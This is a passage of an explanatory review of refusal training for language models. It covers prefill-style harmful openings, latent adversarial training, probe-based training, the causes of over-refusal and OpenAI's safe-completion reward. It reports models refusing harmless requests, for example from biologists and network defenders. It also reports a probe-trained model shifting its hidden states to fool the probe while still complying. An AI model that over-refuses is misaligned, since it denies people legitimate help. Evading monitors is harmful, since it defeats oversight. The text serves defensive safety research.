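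Shallow alignment also suggests a way to preserve refusals during later fine-tuning, which is to hold the first few tokens still. Qi and colleagues multiplied each token's gradient by

weight = 2 × σ( β × log( π₀(token) / π_θ(token) ) )

where π₀ is the chat model before fine-tuning. The weight starts at 1 and falls as the token becomes likelier than it used to be. If a token's probability has doubled, its weight is 0.4 with β = 2 but 0.97 with β = 0.1. They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

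Ordinary fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful output from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the weights, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries scored almost as well (50.1 compared with 51.7). The weights reduced performance more on maths problems, where accuracy rose from 25.5% to 37.4% with them and to 41.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on maths problems had barely affected safety.

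Other researchers have made training affect later tokens without writing odd examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) applies DPO in stages and measures how much training suppresses each token of an unsafe response. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. Standard DPO thus has some effect on these later tokens, as expected, since its loss includes the whole harmful answer. Another approach uses reasoning. Sun and colleagues found that their model's divergence on safety prompts stayed high throughout its reasoning and answer. *Beyond Safe Data*, which moves part of safety training into pretraining, still calls deep alignment an open challenge.

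Bach and colleagues took the chat model's small late changes and amplified them. They trained a copy of the model to match a "teacher" with the logits

teacher = 1.2 × chat model − 0.2 × pretrained model

If a token's logit is 3 in the chat model and 5 in the pretrained one, the teacher's is 2.6, so the token becomes even less likely. A second term penalises large logits on the 100 tokens that the pretrained model favours most relative to the chat model. Before training, harmful openings led to harmful responses in 23% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. After training, they did so in 0.5% to 44% of cases, and scores on a broad knowledge test changed by less than a point.

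Bach and colleagues interpret tokens that the pretrained model favours as a sign of incomplete learning, but these are by definition tokens that later training has made less likely. Most of them were punctuation, formatting and common words. The results fit the simpler reading that the late changes made by safety training are in the right direction but too small. The main results include no test of over-refusal.

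### DeRTa

When a model refuses a request, it nearly always does so at once. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) counted refusals across 800 attack prompts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 478 times within its first five tokens and only twice later. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the counts were 441 and two. The paper argues that this is a handicap because a request may not look harmful until the model has started answering.

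Its method, decoupled refusal training (DeRTa), has a loss with two parts:

L(θ) = E[ −log π_θ(r | x, h₁…h_k) ] + E[ −Σ log π_θ("sorry" | x, h₁…h_t) ]

The first part trains the model to refuse after the first k tokens of a harmful answer, as in Qi and colleagues' method, with k chosen at random up to the answer's full length. The second part trains the model to make "sorry" the next word at every position t in the harmful answer. A harmful answer of 200 tokens gives one example of a switch to refusal in the first part and 200 in the second. The harmful tokens are never targets, so the model doesn't learn to write them.

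The researchers trained Llama-3-70B on 60,000 ordinary examples and 3,000 harmful instructions. The table shows how each part affected the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The first numeric column covers four attacks that require only sending prompts, and the second covers two that assume closer access to the model.

| Training | Prompt-only attacks | Closer access |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 63.6 | 84.5 |
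| Harmful openings only | 55.8 | 30.5 |
| "Sorry" at every position only | 17.6 | 8.5 |
| Both parts | 11.8 | 3.0 |

Training on harmful openings helped a lot against one group of attacks but little against the other, while the "sorry" term helped against both. Standard DPO on the same safety data reduced the success of most attacks but did worse than DeRTa on all of them, so DeRTa's benefit doesn't come just from having harmful answers in the data. About 20% of refusal words in safe responses came after the start with ordinary training, compared with 50% to 55% with the versions of DeRTa.

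A late refusal would help little if the harmful steps came before it. The results were almost the same when any harmful step counted as a failure, because the model usually apologised before giving one.

Llama-3-70B's average helpfulness score fell only slightly, from 81.9 to 81.4. When training started from Meta's finished chat model, the average helpfulness score fell by about two points, while the average attack success rate fell from 34.9% to 2.2%.

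Over-refusal was the larger drawback. The model trained with DeRTa refused 64.0% of the benign XSTest prompts, compared with 18.8% after ordinary safety training. Adding 200 XSTest prompts to the training data reduced this to 18.0%, but average attack success rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. The researchers measured the drop in refusals on the remaining XSTest prompts, which closely resemble the added ones, so it may not carry over to other harmless requests.

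### Training against the worst continuation

Lyu and colleagues argue that depth is only part of the problem, because a model that learns to recover from a harmful opening may still fail if the response turns harmful after a long refusal. They propose finding the point where the model is most likely to continue harmfully and training it to refuse from there.

For each refusal in the training data, they choose 32 random positions. At each one they cut the refusal off, add a 50-token harmful passage, and compute

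Φ = H − R

H is the average log-probability per token of continuing the harmful passage, and R is the same measure for the likeliest of four stock refusals. If H is −0.5 and R is −3 at one position, Φ is 2.5. If they are −1.5 and −1 at another, Φ is −0.5. The model trains on the position with the highest Φ, using the loss

L(θ) = λ × E[ −log π_θ(r | x, worst position) ] + (1 − λ) × E[ −log π_θ(y | x′) ]

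with λ = 0.5.

They compared this with two other ways of fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table gives the percentage of harmful results when 25 or 100 tokens of harmful text appeared inside a refusal or at the start of the response.

| Training | Inside, 25 | Inside, 100 | Start, 25 | Start, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6 | 85.8 | 75.3 | 84.3 |
| Refusals after harmful openings | 18.4 | 34.3 | 3.8 | 20.9 |
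| Worst-case continuations | 2.7 | 5.9 | 6.5 | 21.2 |

Training on harmful openings also partly protected the model against harmful text inside a refusal. Worst-case training worked much better against that text and about as well against harmful openings. Both methods used 50-token passages, and both failed about a fifth of the time when a harmful opening was 100 tokens long. The protection seems to weaken when the harmful text is longer than the passages used in training.

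The gains inside refusals also appeared on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. On Gemma, however, worst-case training gave 13.8% to 29.2% harmful results on harmful openings, compared with 7.1% to 22.6% for the simpler method. The main results don't measure over-refusal or general ability, so it is unknown whether the extra robustness makes either worse. Lyu and colleagues describe the method as a first step, not a finished defence.

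### Disturbing the model's hidden states

Harmful text is one way to put a model into a state where a refusal is unlikely. Latent adversarial training gets there by altering the hidden states directly. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, alternate between two problems:

choose δ to minimise −log π_θ(h | x, δ), with the size of δ limited

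choose θ to minimise −log π_θ(r | x, δ)

Here δ is a disturbance added to the hidden states of the prompt at four layers spread through the network. The first problem finds the disturbance that makes a harmful answer h most likely, and the second trains the weights to refuse despite it. The full loss also lowers the probability of the harmful answer and includes a benign term. The disturbance makes the opening of the refusal unlikely again, which restores the gradient that had faded.

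On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, harmful openings produced harmful responses 48.8% of the time before further training, 13.5% after more refusal training, and 6.8% when the researchers added disturbances to the embeddings and hidden states. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The method took nine times as much computation as refusal training alone. On Llama 2, an earlier method that searches for attack prompts during training took more than 6,500 times as much.

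Sheshadri and colleagues found almost no over-refusal, with the model answering 99.8% of their benign requests. Chen and colleagues later got much less favourable results. They also argued that a model trained against a single disturbance aimed at one fixed harmful answer learns to resist only a narrow range of failures. Their own method learns many disturbances at once, without specifying a harmful answer, and trains the model to refuse under all of them.

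To make the disturbances strong and varied, they record the average shift that each one causes at a deeper layer and use these shifts as the columns of a matrix. They then maximise the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, which is larger when the shifts are longer or more distinct. For example, two shifts of length 1 give a norm of about 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are perpendicular.

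The next table shows the harmfulness scores they report (from 0 to 100), averaged over seven types of attack, and the percentage of benign OR-Bench prompts that each model refused. "Single target" is Sheshadri and colleagues' approach.

| Model and training | Harmfulness under attack | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 29.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, single target | 10.2 | 21.5 |
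| Qwen2.5-7B, many disturbances | 4.1 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 15.7 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, single target | 6.6 | 38.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, many disturbances | 4.2 | 19.5 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 50.8 | 1.2 |
| Mistral-7B, single target | 12.7 | 4.7 |
| Mistral-7B, many disturbances | 5.3 | 4.2 |

Variety improved both columns on every model, but over-refusal was still about two to three times its original level. The true increase may be larger, because Chen and colleagues trained on 1,000 other borderline prompts from OR-Bench. In a separate experiment, the 64 most dissimilar disturbances worked as well as all 512, so variety seems to matter more than number. The model trained without any disturbance fitted the refusal examples fastest and was the least robust, as one would expect if it had mainly learned to produce the opening.

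Training on hidden states can also make refusal more fragile in one respect. Abbas, Petrova and Lyons (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared Llama-2-7B's hidden states on harmful and harmless instructions. After latent adversarial training, two components accounted for about 75% of the variation in the differences, well above the share in models trained in other ways. Attempts to disable refusal worked less well with directions taken from other models, but better with directions from the model itself.

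### Training against harmfulness probes

Every method so far still specifies a refusal as the target. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) drops the target and penalises hidden states that a probe classifies as harmful. The model writes its own response, and the loss is

L(θ) = average over response tokens of max( 0, 1 + z ) + β × D(original ‖ new model)

where z is the probe's score for a token, with positive values meaning harmful, and the divergence covers benign conversations only. A token with a score of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the sum, and one with a score of −2 adds nothing. Since the penalty applies at every token, it reaches the whole response. Some versions use 16 probes and add up their penalties.

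The researchers tested this on two models that rarely refused: a Llama chat model whose refusals they had removed, and an early Mistral chat model. When they kept the probes fixed, the probe loss fell to zero but the models kept complying, with a harmfulness score above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training had moved the hidden states to the safe side of the probes without changing behaviour much. When they updated the probes after each training step, harmfulness fell substantially, and the chosen models kept at least 95% of their general ability. A new probe could still detect harmful content about as well as before training.

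With small datasets, this balanced safety and ability better than DPO on Mistral, but with 5,000 pairs the two were comparable. However, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the models' responses to harmful prompts. Asked for a bomb-making tutorial, one model explained that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other responses looked compliant but contained nothing usable, and many, especially from Mistral, were disrupted text. The probe penalises harmful content but gives the model no example of a good reply.

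## Why trained models refuse harmless requests

DeRTa made refusals harder to bypass, but it also more than tripled refusals of harmless XSTest prompts. Over-refusal like this occurs even when every training prompt is labeled correctly. The invented logit example had no benign training prompts, but models trained on thousands of them over-refuse too, because refusals learned on harmful prompts generalize to similar benign ones.

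### Harmless phrases that trigger refusals

Most of the words in a harmful request are usually harmless. Xue and colleagues give the example of a request for help making a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as real customers. Only the deception is harmful, but the training data pairs the refusal with the whole prompt, so the model can also learn to associate refusing with making a video, endorsing a product or the words "Can you help me". The researchers call these harmless cues refusal triggers.

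To extract the triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training prompt and rewrite the prompt to keep those events without the harm. If GPT-4o then declined to answer the rewritten prompt, they repeated the extraction. GPT-4o also reworded each trigger at three levels. Level 1 kept every detail, level 2 could drop one, and level 3 could drop any number. The filing-cabinet request, for instance, became a general question about obtaining documents safely from an office.

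The table shows the percentage of these prompts that a Llama-3 model refused. The benign term in the last column had four times the weight of the refusal term.

| Prompt | Before training | Refusals only | With a benign term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.6 | 100.0 | 71.4 |
| Level 1 | 3.2 | 100.0 | 70.6 |
| Level 2 | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 |
| Level 3 | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 |

Even with the benign term, the model refused most of the triggers. It refused fewer as the wording moved further from the harmful originals.

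In a second test, the researchers trained Llama 2 on refusals alone and gave it ordinary requests from a collection called Koala. They measured the cosine similarity between each request's hidden states and those of the triggers, averaged it over layers 15 onward, and kept the 5 to 20 closest triggers. Requests that the model refused were closer to the triggers than requests it answered. This is a correlation, and the triggers closely resemble the harmful prompts they came from, so the test can't show whether the model reacts to the harmless phrases or to a broader resemblance to harmful prompts.

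The remedy is to train the model to answer the triggers. On Qwen2.5, replacing Alpaca with this data cut refusals from 74.1% to 0.8% on questions about SQL, a database language with commands such as "drop" and "execute". The results depend heavily on how closely the benign data match the harmful data. When Xue and colleagues trained Llama-3 on level 2 rewordings instead of the triggers, refusals on Koala rose from 21.1% to 54.6%, while successful attacks on SORRY-Bench fell from 8.0% to 3.5%. In their supervised fine-tuning results, refusals stayed above the level before safety training on almost every test, although they write that their method brings refusals below that level.

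### How one update spreads

Lu and colleagues explain over-refusal through learning dynamics, the study of how training on one example changes a model's predictions on another. They simplify the problem by looking only at the first token of the response. If the model takes a small training step on prompt x with target token y, its log-probabilities for the first token after another prompt x′ change by about

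Δ log π(· | x′) = −η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y)

Here η is the learning rate. G is the error on the training prompt, meaning the gap between the model's token probabilities and the target. A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. K is the similarity term:

K(x′, x) = J(x′) × J(x)ᵀ

J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the logits for prompt x with respect to the model's weights. K is large when the same weights affect both prompts' logits in similar ways.

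Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a single logit determines the chance of refusal and starts at −3 for every prompt, which gives a 5% chance. Let K be 1 between a harmful prompt and itself, 0.8 between that prompt and a harmless lookalike, and 0.2 between it and an ordinary request. Training that raises the harmful prompt's logit by 6 then raises the lookalike's by 4.8 and the ordinary request's by 1.2. After training, the model refuses the harmful prompt 95% of the time, the lookalike 86% and the ordinary request 14%. If K for the lookalike were 0.3 instead, the model would refuse it 23% of the time.

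Because of the same coupling, training the model to answer the harmless lookalike also lowers the refusal logit for the harmful prompt. This is why data that reduce over-refusal often weaken refusals of harmful requests.

K is too large to compute in full for a model with billions of weights, so Lu and colleagues approximated its overall size. They compared 25 harmful prompts and 25 lookalikes from XSTest with 25 ordinary prompts from Alpaca. The similarity between harmful prompts and lookalikes was high from the start of refusal training to the end, so standard fine-tuning had not taught the model to separate them.

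The size of K measures how strongly one prompt affects another but not in which direction. The refusal probabilities show the direction, and they rose together for harmful prompts and lookalikes. The roughly 10% figure for ordinary prompts comes from a single example, the hurricane request, but Lu and colleagues also saw a sharp rise across 300 Alpaca prompts.

Refusal triggers may be one source of a large K, because prompts that share the same phrases are likely to depend on many of the same weights.

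### Separating harmful prompts from their lookalikes

Lu and colleagues' remedy, Discernment via Contrastive Refinement (DCR), is meant to reduce K before refusal training begins. It uses 500 harmful prompts and the 250 harmless prompts from XSTest. A contrastive loss makes the hidden states at a middle layer more alike for two prompts of the same kind and less alike for a harmful prompt and a harmless one. The loss has the strongest effect on the pairs that the model separates worst. DCR keeps the layers above this middle layer frozen.

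The researchers prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the size of K has an upper limit that falls as the hidden states become less similar. K doesn't have to fall when this limit does, but they also measured K and found that it fell substantially between harmful prompts and lookalikes.

They then trained the models on the same mixture of Alpaca examples and refusals as before. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts the models answered on two tests and the percentage of their responses to harmful prompts that were safe.

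| Model and training | OR-Bench answered | OKTest answered | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, refusals | 72 | 75 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, DCR then refusals | 83 | 86 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, refusals | 34 | 87 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DCR then refusals | 71 | 94 | 94 |
| Llama-3-8B, refusals | 59 | 89 | 93 |
| Llama-3-8B, DCR then refusals | 85 | 92 | 91 |

The extra stage lowered the safety scores of the two larger models by only one or two points, but it also affected their other abilities. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 45% to 39%, and a judge preferred its answers to those of the model without DCR only 46% of the time.

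DCR did less well in a later test. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared it with plain supervised fine-tuning on three older chat models, using data that already included 100 answered lookalikes. DCR answered more harmless prompts in only seven of 15 comparisons and scored lower in all six safety comparisons. Lu and colleagues had found that DCR beat fine-tuning on OR-Bench even when the fine-tuning data included lookalikes, so the disagreement may come from the later test's starting models, which had already been through safety training, or from its much smaller dataset of 500 examples.

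The later paper asks why a model refuses lookalikes even when the training data show it answering them. For a lookalike x′, let

m = log P(refusal | x′) − log P(answer | x′)

and let g_h, g_r and g_a be the gradients of the loss for refusing harmful prompts, refusing the lookalike and answering it. A small step on the harmful prompts changes m by about

η × (g_r − g_a) · g_h

On Llama-2-7B, g_h was more similar to g_r than to g_a, so each of these steps made the model relatively more likely to refuse the lookalike. The gradients for different harmful prompts were also very similar, so their effects added up, while the gradients for benign prompts pointed in many directions.

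The proposed method, GOAL, finds the ten main directions of the gradients from harmful prompts, removes them from the updates on harmless prompts that look harmful, and adds a contrastive loss. Compared with plain fine-tuning, GOAL raised the share of OR-Bench prompts that Llama-2-13B answered from 59% to 73%, with safety on JailbreakBench unchanged at 97%. Some training prompts came from OR-Bench, but the share also rose from 94% to 97% on OKTest, which supplied no training prompts.

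### Refusing without the stock sentence

If harmful prompts have similar gradients partly because their refusals are repetitive, varying the wording of those refusals should make models refuse fewer harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* tests this by splitting each refusal into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained models on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 safety examples, and changed only the form of the safety responses. The table gives the percentage of prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered. MaliciousInstruct is a set of harmful requests.

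| Safety responses in training | XSTest, harmless | OKTest, harmless | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then explanation | 39 | 41 | 2 |
| Explanation, then statement | 60 | 54 | 4 |
| Statement only | 48 | 44 | 2 |
| Explanation only | 71 | 60 | 6 |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 80 | 72 | 5 |

Removing the statement almost doubled the share of XSTest prompts the model answered. On four sets of harder harmful prompts, including jailbreaks, the model complied 20% of the time without the statement and 21% with it.

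Repeating the same refusal statement seems to matter as well as its meaning. When the researchers replaced the statement with "Thank you for asking!", the model answered only 44% of harmless XSTest prompts. Using 15 different refusal statements raised the figure to 55%, still well below the 71% for explanations alone. With a fixed opening, the model learns the same first tokens for every harmful prompt, and refusal training changes those tokens most.

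In another experiment, the researchers added the statement only to training responses whose prompts contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", about 51 of the 256 responses had the statement, and the share of harmless "shoot" questions answered fell from 88% to 72%. That share stayed at 88% to 90% when the word was "kill", "drug", "money" or "steal" instead. The result for "money" was less clear, because the share of money questions answered fell whichever word the researchers chose.

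### Training the model to answer

*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces about 15,000 training prompts that sound harmful but are benign. One model writes a prompt, another challenges whether it is harmless, and the dataset includes the prompt only if at least one model in a test group refuses it. The example answers acknowledge both a safe and an unsafe reading of the request, help with the safe one and explain the risk in the other.

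Adding 1,300 of these examples to 12,000 general ones raised Llama-3-8B's rate of useful responses on the dataset's own test from 57.4% to 98.8%. The rate rose less on OR-Bench, from 44.6% to 64.7%, so matched prompts again helped most with requests like those in training. The measure also counts a careful partial answer as a success on both harmful and harmless prompts, which favors the style of the training examples.

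Reinforcement learning can directly reward a model for answering harmless requests. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses a safety score on harmful prompts and a task-completion score on harmless ones, including ambiguous requests. This gave a better trade-off between safety and task completion than using a single preference score for all prompts.

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, add a reward for harmful reasoning. They propose that a model can refuse fewer ambiguous requests if it can think through a harmful reading and still return to a safe answer. In their first attempt, every token earned the combined reward for harmful reasoning and a safe answer. The answers soon became safe, but the reasoning kept growing more harmful, even on harmless prompts, where the answers became less helpful. The same weights and KL penalty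 applied to harmful and harmless prompts, so training on one kind affected the other.

Scoring the reasoning and the answer separately fixed this. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 0.930 on a combined measure of resistance to attacks and willingness to answer, up from 0.892 when training rewarded only the safety of answers to harmful prompts. The measure is a quadratic mean, which slightly favours uneven scores. For example, scores of 100% and 80% give 0.906, while two scores of 90% give 0.900. The method also trains the model to write harmful material in its reasoning, which is a problem if users can read the reasoning.

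*The Alignment Waltz* (2025) trains a second model to give feedback on the first model's responses and rewards the second model when those responses improve. Detailed feedback worked better than a template sentence that labeled the response as unsafe or an over-refusal.

### What the remedies cost

The next table compares each of five remedies with training without it in the same study. All figures are percentages. The harmless prompts come from OR-Bench, except in the fourth row, which uses XSTest.

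| Remedy | Model | Harmless prompts answered | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering refusal triggers | Llama-3-8B, uncensored | 0.2 → 40.8 | 1.4 → 8.0 |
| DCR | Llama-3-8B | 59 → 85 | 7 → 9 |
| GOAL | Llama-2-13B | 59 → 73 | 3 → 3 |
| Explanations without a refusal | Llama-3.1-8B | 39 → 71 | 2 → 6 |
| Answers that cover both readings | Llama-3-8B | 44.6 → 64.7 | 5.3 → 4.4 |

The studies use different harmful prompts and judges, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. In the first row, for example, any response without a stock refusal phrase counts as a harmful answer. Still, over-refusal fell by 14 to 41 points, while the change in harmful answers ranged from a 1-point fall to a 7-point rise. The 7-point rise means almost six times as many harmful answers, which may be acceptable for insults but would be hard to accept for weapons.

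The loss of safety can be larger with reinforcement learning. When Xue and colleagues used their triggers with a rule-based reward, refusals on OR-Bench fell from 98.5% to 57.1%, but successful attacks on SORRY-Bench rose from 8.2% to 25.3%.

### How much over-refusal is acceptable

One argument for accepting some over-refusal rests on the severity of the harm. Suppose that refusing a harmless request costs 1 unit and answering a harmful one costs C units. If a request has a probability p of being harmful, refusing is the better choice when

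p > 1 / (1 + C)

If C is 9, the model should refuse when the chance of harm is above 10%. If C is 9,999, it should refuse when the chance is above one in 10,000, even though nearly all requests close to that threshold are harmless.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models strictly refuse general users who ask about a narrow set of the most dangerous biology topics, such as how to obtain high-risk pathogens. Vetted scientists could get help with dual-use research, and models would answer anyone's questions about ordinary biology or basic facts about risky subjects. The paper argues that models can withhold knowledge that could enable a catastrophe without obstructing most research, because such knowledge is a tiny fraction of the field.

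In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) argue that no technical test can set the right level of refusal, because it depends on values and on who has access to the model. They gave AI agents 61 tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks with a concealed hazard. Nearly all of the 16 set-ups refused the published research tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Over-refusal therefore hindered biologists without providing the protection that might justify it. Retraining the models would fix only part of this, because most refusals came from the providers' filters. The filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, while the model itself refused 4%.

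A model that refuses more often doesn't necessarily have better judgement. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models matched prompts about benign, borderline and dual-use proteins. Grok 4.20 was the best at refusing dual-use prompts while answering benign ones, but it ranked seventh for refusals overall. This comparison treats refusing a dual-use prompt as correct, which is open to dispute because one such prompt asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, and a scientist might want that for a treatment.

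Refusals of harmless requests most affect people whose legitimate work resembles an attack. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend computer networks against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of all the requests, but 34.3% of those about analysing malware and 43.8% of those about making systems more secure. The wider meaning of a prompt predicted refusals much better than attack-related words did, which fits the similarity account.

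The models refused 21.8% of prompts that said the work was authorised and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed the mention of authorisation but kept the task, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so more sensitive tasks can explain at most part of the gap. Attackers often claim authorisation too, and models may have learned to treat the claim as a sign of an attack. Emotional wording may cause a similar problem for people in distress. *EmoRSS* (2026) reports that it moves a model's hidden states toward refusal on harmless requests and leads to more refusals.

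Campbell and colleagues argue that this gives attackers an advantage, because they can switch to models without safety training while defenders often can't. If so, each refusal prevents less harm than assumed in the severity argument, and C should be lower. They did not measure which tools attackers use. Marshall and colleagues see the gaps between models as a reason for developers to adopt a common minimum standard, so that someone refused by one model can't simply get the dangerous information from another.

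## Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

A model can infer little about what a user will do with an answer from the user's wording or claim to be authorised. In August 2025, Yuan and colleagues argued that, for dual-use prompts, developers should stop basing training on guesses about intent and judge the answer itself. Their method, safe-completion, rewards a response for being both safe and helpful, whether or not it refuses. OpenAI introduced it with GPT-5.

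### One question in two wordings

The main example concerns pyrogen, a material common in fireworks. In one prompt, worded like an engineering exercise, the user asks for the electrical specifications needed to ignite a small amount of it from a distance. In another, the user opens with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance" and asks for the same figures. OpenAI's o3, which had undergone refusal training, answered the first prompt in full and refused the second in one line.

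Neither prompt shows what the user plans to do, so guessing intent more accurately wouldn't solve the problem. A developer who relies on refusals must either block the whole topic or answer fully whenever the wording seems innocent. Yuan and colleagues prefer to control how much usable detail the answer contains, because the figures are equally dangerous in both cases.

GPT-5 withheld the figures even when answering the innocent version of the prompt. It explained why, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered a circuit model without numbers. Its answer is safer than o3's but less useful to a licensed pyrotechnician. Judging the output makes legitimate users more likely to be denied details they need when their intent is unclear, unless the developer gives verified professionals wider access, as Marshall and colleagues propose for biology.

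OpenAI's revised policy on illicit wrongdoing prohibits "meaningful facilitation", which is help that would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. A model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, for example. But if a user states a clear intention to cause harm, the model should still decline, even if the policy would otherwise allow the information.

### Three ways to respond

The supervised stage follows deliberative alignment, but instead of telling the model to choose between complying and refusing, it offers three options:

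- **Direct answer:** answer fully when the request is harmless.
- **Safe-completion:** give high-level guidance without operational detail when the policy restricts the content but doesn't forbid it.
- **Refusal with redirection:** decline, give a brief reason and suggest alternatives when even a partial answer would be unsafe.

In one training example, a user asks about paying for gum and walking out of the shop with earbuds hidden in a bag. The target response declines, mentions the legal consequences and suggests saving up for the earbuds. This resembles the "hostage negotiator" behavior that Bai and colleagues wanted but had few examples of in their data.

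### Helpfulness times safety

In the reinforcement learning stage, one reward model scores safety, s, from 0 for a severe or definite violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance. Another scores helpfulness, h, from 0 to 1. It gives credit for doing what the user asked, and also for indirect help such as a well-explained refusal or a safe alternative. The reward is

r = h × s

The table applies this to four invented responses to a harmful prompt.

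| Response | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Harmful full answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Fuller answer with a mild violation | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

The harmful answer earns 0 under the product h × s, but it would earn 1 under the sum h + s, almost as much as the bare refusal's 1.1. The product also discourages over-refusal without a separate reward term for benign prompts, because a full answer to a benign prompt can earn 1 while a bare refusal earns only 0.1.

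Yuan and colleagues describe the goal as maximising helpfulness while "strictly adhering" to the safety policy, but the product doesn't enforce that. In the table, the mild violation scores higher than the safe alternative, because raising helpfulness from 0.6 to 0.9 increases the product as long as the safety score stays above two-thirds. A strict constraint would rule out the violation however helpful it was. The product does avoid one weakness of Safe RLHF's limit on average cost, which lets a very safe response to one prompt offset a harmful response to another.

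A reward of zero is also a weak deterrent when the safety score is uncertain. Suppose a full answer has h = 1, and the safety model gives it s = 0 with probability q and s = 1 otherwise. Its expected reward is 1 − q, which exceeds the safe alternative's 0.6 whenever q is below 40%. *SafeSearch* (2025), a method for training models that search the web, gives unsafe answers a negative score and credits helpfulness only in safe ones. With a penalty of −1, the full answer's expected reward here would be 1 − 2q, which exceeds 0.6 only when q is below 20%.

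The trade-off also appears in practice. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) trained a Mistral model on the product of a safety score and a helpfulness score, under five different content policies. With online reinforcement learning, their own safety scorer led to a higher product but lower safety than one based on Llama-3.1 under all five policies. Under a policy for an Arab publisher, their scorer led to a safety score of 0.77 and a helpfulness score of 4.75, compared with 0.92 and 3.80 for the Llama-based scorer.

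Jiang and colleagues attribute this gap to the Llama-based version being overly conservative. Both versions were trained with a reward calculated as a product, so the experiment can't show how another kind of reward would have performed. The safety scores were much closer with a second training algorithm.

### What OpenAI found

Yuan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on two models built like o4-mini. One had refusal training and the other had safe-completion training, but their architecture, amount of safety training and other data were the same. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides their safety training. Each model responded four times to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, and AI graders scored the responses.

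In the controlled pair, safe-completion improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. Among safe responses, helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts, and by more than a point on a four-point scale on malicious prompts. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

Part of the large gain on malicious prompts comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1, a response that offers safety education 2, and one with concrete alternatives 3. A model that adds such advice to its refusals will therefore gain at least a point. OpenAI also used its own graders and content policies to measure much the same qualities that training had rewarded.

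As a partial check, three to five human reviewers judged each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. The last column shows the share of comparisons in which reviewers found each model's response more helpful than its counterpart's, and ties make up the rest.

| Model | Share of responses safe | Share more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 0.87 | 0.30 |
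| Controlled, safe-completion | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o3 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.90 | 0.56 |

The reviewers confirmed the gain in helpfulness, but the safety gain in the controlled pair was small. The share of responses they rated clearly unsafe fell by a third in that pair and by half from o3 to GPT-5.

However, the AI graders found the controlled safe-completion model slightly less safe than its refusal-trained counterpart on malicious prompts in the illicit category. This category includes cybercrime and weapons, and accounts for about two-thirds of all test prompts. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures are probably mild. The product reward is one possible explanation, because trying to be useful to someone with a harmful aim leaves more room for small violations than refusing does.

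To measure severity, another AI grader rated the harm of each unsafe response without seeing the policy. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the controlled models were about equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. In the production pair, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses were rated moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

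A model could lower the share of its unsafe responses that are serious just by adding mild failures. But GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe responses overall on these prompts, so its serious failures did become rarer. Safe-completion may not explain the whole improvement, because GPT-5 was a newer and more capable model. Even the controlled experiment changed both the supervised examples and the reward, so it is unclear how much the product reward contributed.

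### Tests from outside OpenAI

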